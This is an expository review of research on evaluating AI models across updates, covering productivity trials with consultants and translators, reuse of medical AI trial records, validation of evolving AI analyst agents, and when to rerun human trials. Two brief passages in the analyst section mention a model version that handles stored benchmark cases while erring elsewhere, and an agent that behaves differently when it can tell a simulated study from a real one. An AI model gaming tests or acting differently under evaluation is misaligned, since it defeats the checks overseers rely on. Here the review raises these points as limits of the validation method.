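In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) estimated how much faster people work with newer models. Merali randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to do professional tasks with one of 13 models or without AI. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. People finished about 8% faster for each year newer their model was (p ≈ 0.04).

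That p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 15% per year. Merali extends the 8% over five years to forecast a 20% rise in US productivity over a decade. Over five years, the interval compounds to a 2% to 55% reduction in working time, a range that doesn't include uncertainty about whether the trend will continue.

Merali gives the control group a release date of November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. If the regression includes the control group, part of the 8% slope reflects the difference between having AI and not having it, rather than progress between models. A regression on the AI groups alone would separate the two.

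Merali's quality results show why researchers can't rely on testing models without users. On analytical tasks, the models' own answers improved by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale for each tenfold increase in training compute. The answers of people who used those models averaged about 4.35, with no significant trend (p-value ≈ 0.85). The strongest models scored between 5 and 6 alone, so people apparently made those models' answers worse. In the formula, p rose but people didn't pass on the improvement. The result doesn't prove that quality stayed exactly flat, because 500 people divided evenly among 14 groups would be only about 36 per group.

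An earlier trial with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), had a different result. It gave each of 300 professional translators one of 13 models or no AI. Translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in the model's training compute. Perhaps translators could recognise a good translation and leave it alone more easily than consultants could recognise a good report. A trend measured on one task may not apply to another.

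An old result may not apply to different users either. A tenfold increase in compute cut slower translators' working time by 21.1%, but faster translators' by only 4.9%. A translation agency that employs only fast translators can therefore expect the next model to save less time than the average trend suggests.

### Reusing a trial of medical AI

Some medical AI gives a simple output, such as an alarm when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) work out what an old randomised trial of such a tool can establish about an updated model.

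Researchers can run the new model on the records of patients in the old trial. When its output matches that of a tested model, the trial provides evidence of how patients fare after that output. There is no such evidence if the new model raises an alarm for a kind of patient for whom no tested model did. Suppose the new model and a tested one agree on 90% of patients, and 80% of those patients survived. If doctors respond to both models in the same way, survival in that group should also be 80% under the new model. Survival among the other 10% of patients could be anything from 0% to 100%, so overall survival would be between 72% and 82%.

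Doctors may take the same alarm more seriously if it comes from a more accurate model. Chen and Oberst allow for this by assuming that, for a given output, better model performance never leads to a worse outcome. They also assume that when the model raises no alarm, doctors act as they would without AI. This second assumption could fail if doctors become less watchful when a reliable model raises no alarm.

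If the trial included at least two models with different accuracy, researchers can check both assumptions by comparing outcomes among patients for whom the two models gave the same output. If these patients did worse with the more accurate model, the first assumption is false. If those for whom neither model raised an alarm did better with one model than with the other, the second is false. Passing these checks doesn't prove the assumptions, but being able to run them is a good reason to include several models in a trial, as Chen and Oberst recommend.

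They also warn against adopting an update just because it is more accurate. In their simulation, one new model predicts disease with 62.5% accuracy and another with 47.5%. Calculations from the simulation's probabilities show that about 48% of patients survive with the more accurate model and 71% with the other. Many of the more accurate model's alarms are for obvious cases, where an alarm does little good, while the other model alerts doctors to patients they might have missed.

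*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes using old trial records to replace part of a new trial. Its main example is Mirai, an AI model that estimates breast cancer risk from mammograms. In a simulated trial, researchers randomly offer extra MRI scans to some of the women Mirai rates as high-risk. An earlier model also rated 46.6% of Mirai's high-risk group as high-risk, so a completed trial of the earlier model would already contain evidence about women like them.

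A conventional trial of Mirai would need 20,392 women. Reusing 9,503 records from the earlier trial would cut recruitment to 10,889 and save about $2.85 million on MRI scans. The saving depends on how similar the models are. Mirai's high-risk group overlapped by only 2.5% with that of a third model, trained to assess breast density instead of cancer risk.

The old records are valid substitutes only if the two trials have similar patients, define outcomes in the same way and offer the same care. Nercessian and colleagues give the example of tamoxifen, a drug that helps prevent breast cancer. If more high-risk women take it now than during the earlier trial, fewer of them will develop the disease, and combining the two sets of records could bias the result.

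Nercessian and colleagues also assume that patients with the same prediction get the same care whichever model made it. Chen and Oberst expect care to vary with how much doctors trust the model. The assumption is reasonable when the trial's protocol determines who gets a scan, but much less so when the model raises an alarm that a busy doctor can ignore.

Neither method would work well for a chatbot, because two releases rarely give the same reply and each reply affects what the user asks next. Researchers could use these methods only if they could reduce the chatbot's advice to a few categories, such as "go to hospital" and "stay at home", and the rest of the conversation did not affect what people did.

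### Validating an AI analyst that keeps changing

In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun and colleagues consider AI agents that run statistical tests and are frequently updated. They want to keep the false positive rate, the chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, at or below 5% however many times the agent changes.

Checking each update separately isn't enough, because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of checks. If a developer proposes 20 faulty versions and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing the same benchmark is also unsafe, because a version can learn to handle the stored test cases correctly while making errors on other cases.

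In this method, researchers freeze each proposed update and simulate fresh datasets in which there is no real effect. They count how often the new version reports one and calculate an upper confidence limit for its false positive rate. They deploy the version only if that limit is at most 4.52% in every simulated scenario. They also cap the risk of a wrong approval at about 0.24% for the first update, about 0.06% for the second, and so on. The caps shrink fast enough to keep the total lifetime risk below 0.5%, even with unlimited updates.

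Sun and colleagues tried this on an agent that judges whether two versions of a drug deliver the same amount of active substance, and on one that decides whether to launch new features in a shopping app. Without validation, the false positive rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%. With validation, they stayed at or below 4.5%, and the agents kept 82% and 96% of the ability to detect real effects that the best valid updates would have given them. On the drug task, testing against a fixed benchmark led to accepting a version with a false positive rate above 5% in a fifth of the runs.

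The guarantee applies only if real data resemble one of the simulated scenarios. When Sun and colleagues tried 690 other scenarios for the drug agent, the false positive rate exceeded 5% in at most 24, and never by more than 0.8 percentage points. The method also assumes that the agent can't tell a simulated study from a real one and behave differently. If researchers validate the agent by running it in full, they have to use a single snapshot of the underlying model.

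Researchers can avoid pinning the model version by limiting what the model decides. Suppose the model can only choose among five analyses, each written in ordinary code. Researchers then validate with a stricter rule that counts a false positive if any of the five would report an effect when none exists. The result holds whichever analysis the model chooses, so a new model needs no new test as long as the five analyses stay the same.

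This approach is practical because researchers can simulate thousands of datasets that contain no real effect. They can't simulate a classroom in the same way, so the method can validate an AI that analyses a school trial but not the AI tutor that the pupils use.

### When to repeat a human trial

One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that reviewers ask why a team didn't try another model, as if a human trial were a benchmark that anyone could rerun. The team would have to recruit a new group of participants for each model. Whether another trial is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do and how long the new result would stay useful.

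Suppose a ministry pays $2 million a year for an AI tutor. The provider has just replaced the model, and the ministry thinks there is a 20% chance that the new tutor is worthless. A trial would cost $300,000, and the ministry expects the provider to replace the model again in 18 months. A year-long trial could prevent at most six months of wasted spending, for an expected saving of 0.2 × $1 million, or $200,000, which is less than the trial would cost. A three-month trial could prevent up to 15 months of wasted spending, for an expected saving of 0.2 × $2.5 million, or $500,000.

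This calculation assumes that the trial gives the right answer and that a bad tutor only wastes money. If the tutor might also lower pupils' scores, a new trial is worth more. It is also worth more if it measures something useful for later releases, such as how often pupils copy answers or ignore the tutor's hints.

For severe misuse, even a small chance of a large increase in risk can justify an expensive trial. Testers can begin by running the old and new models on the same dangerous tasks without human participants. A large improvement is a reason to test people with the new model. Without an improvement, a trial is less urgent, but the new model could still help people more if its instructions are easier to follow.

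Another practitioner suggested to Paskov and colleagues that researchers make more use of phased launches. Companies often can't give a new product to everyone at once, so the people still waiting can serve as a comparison group at little extra cost. A ministry could do the same by choosing at random which schools get the new tutor first. The comparison would measure the difference between the new tutor and the old one. The ministry could add that difference to the old trial's estimate if pupils, lessons and use of other AI hadn't changed much since the old trial.
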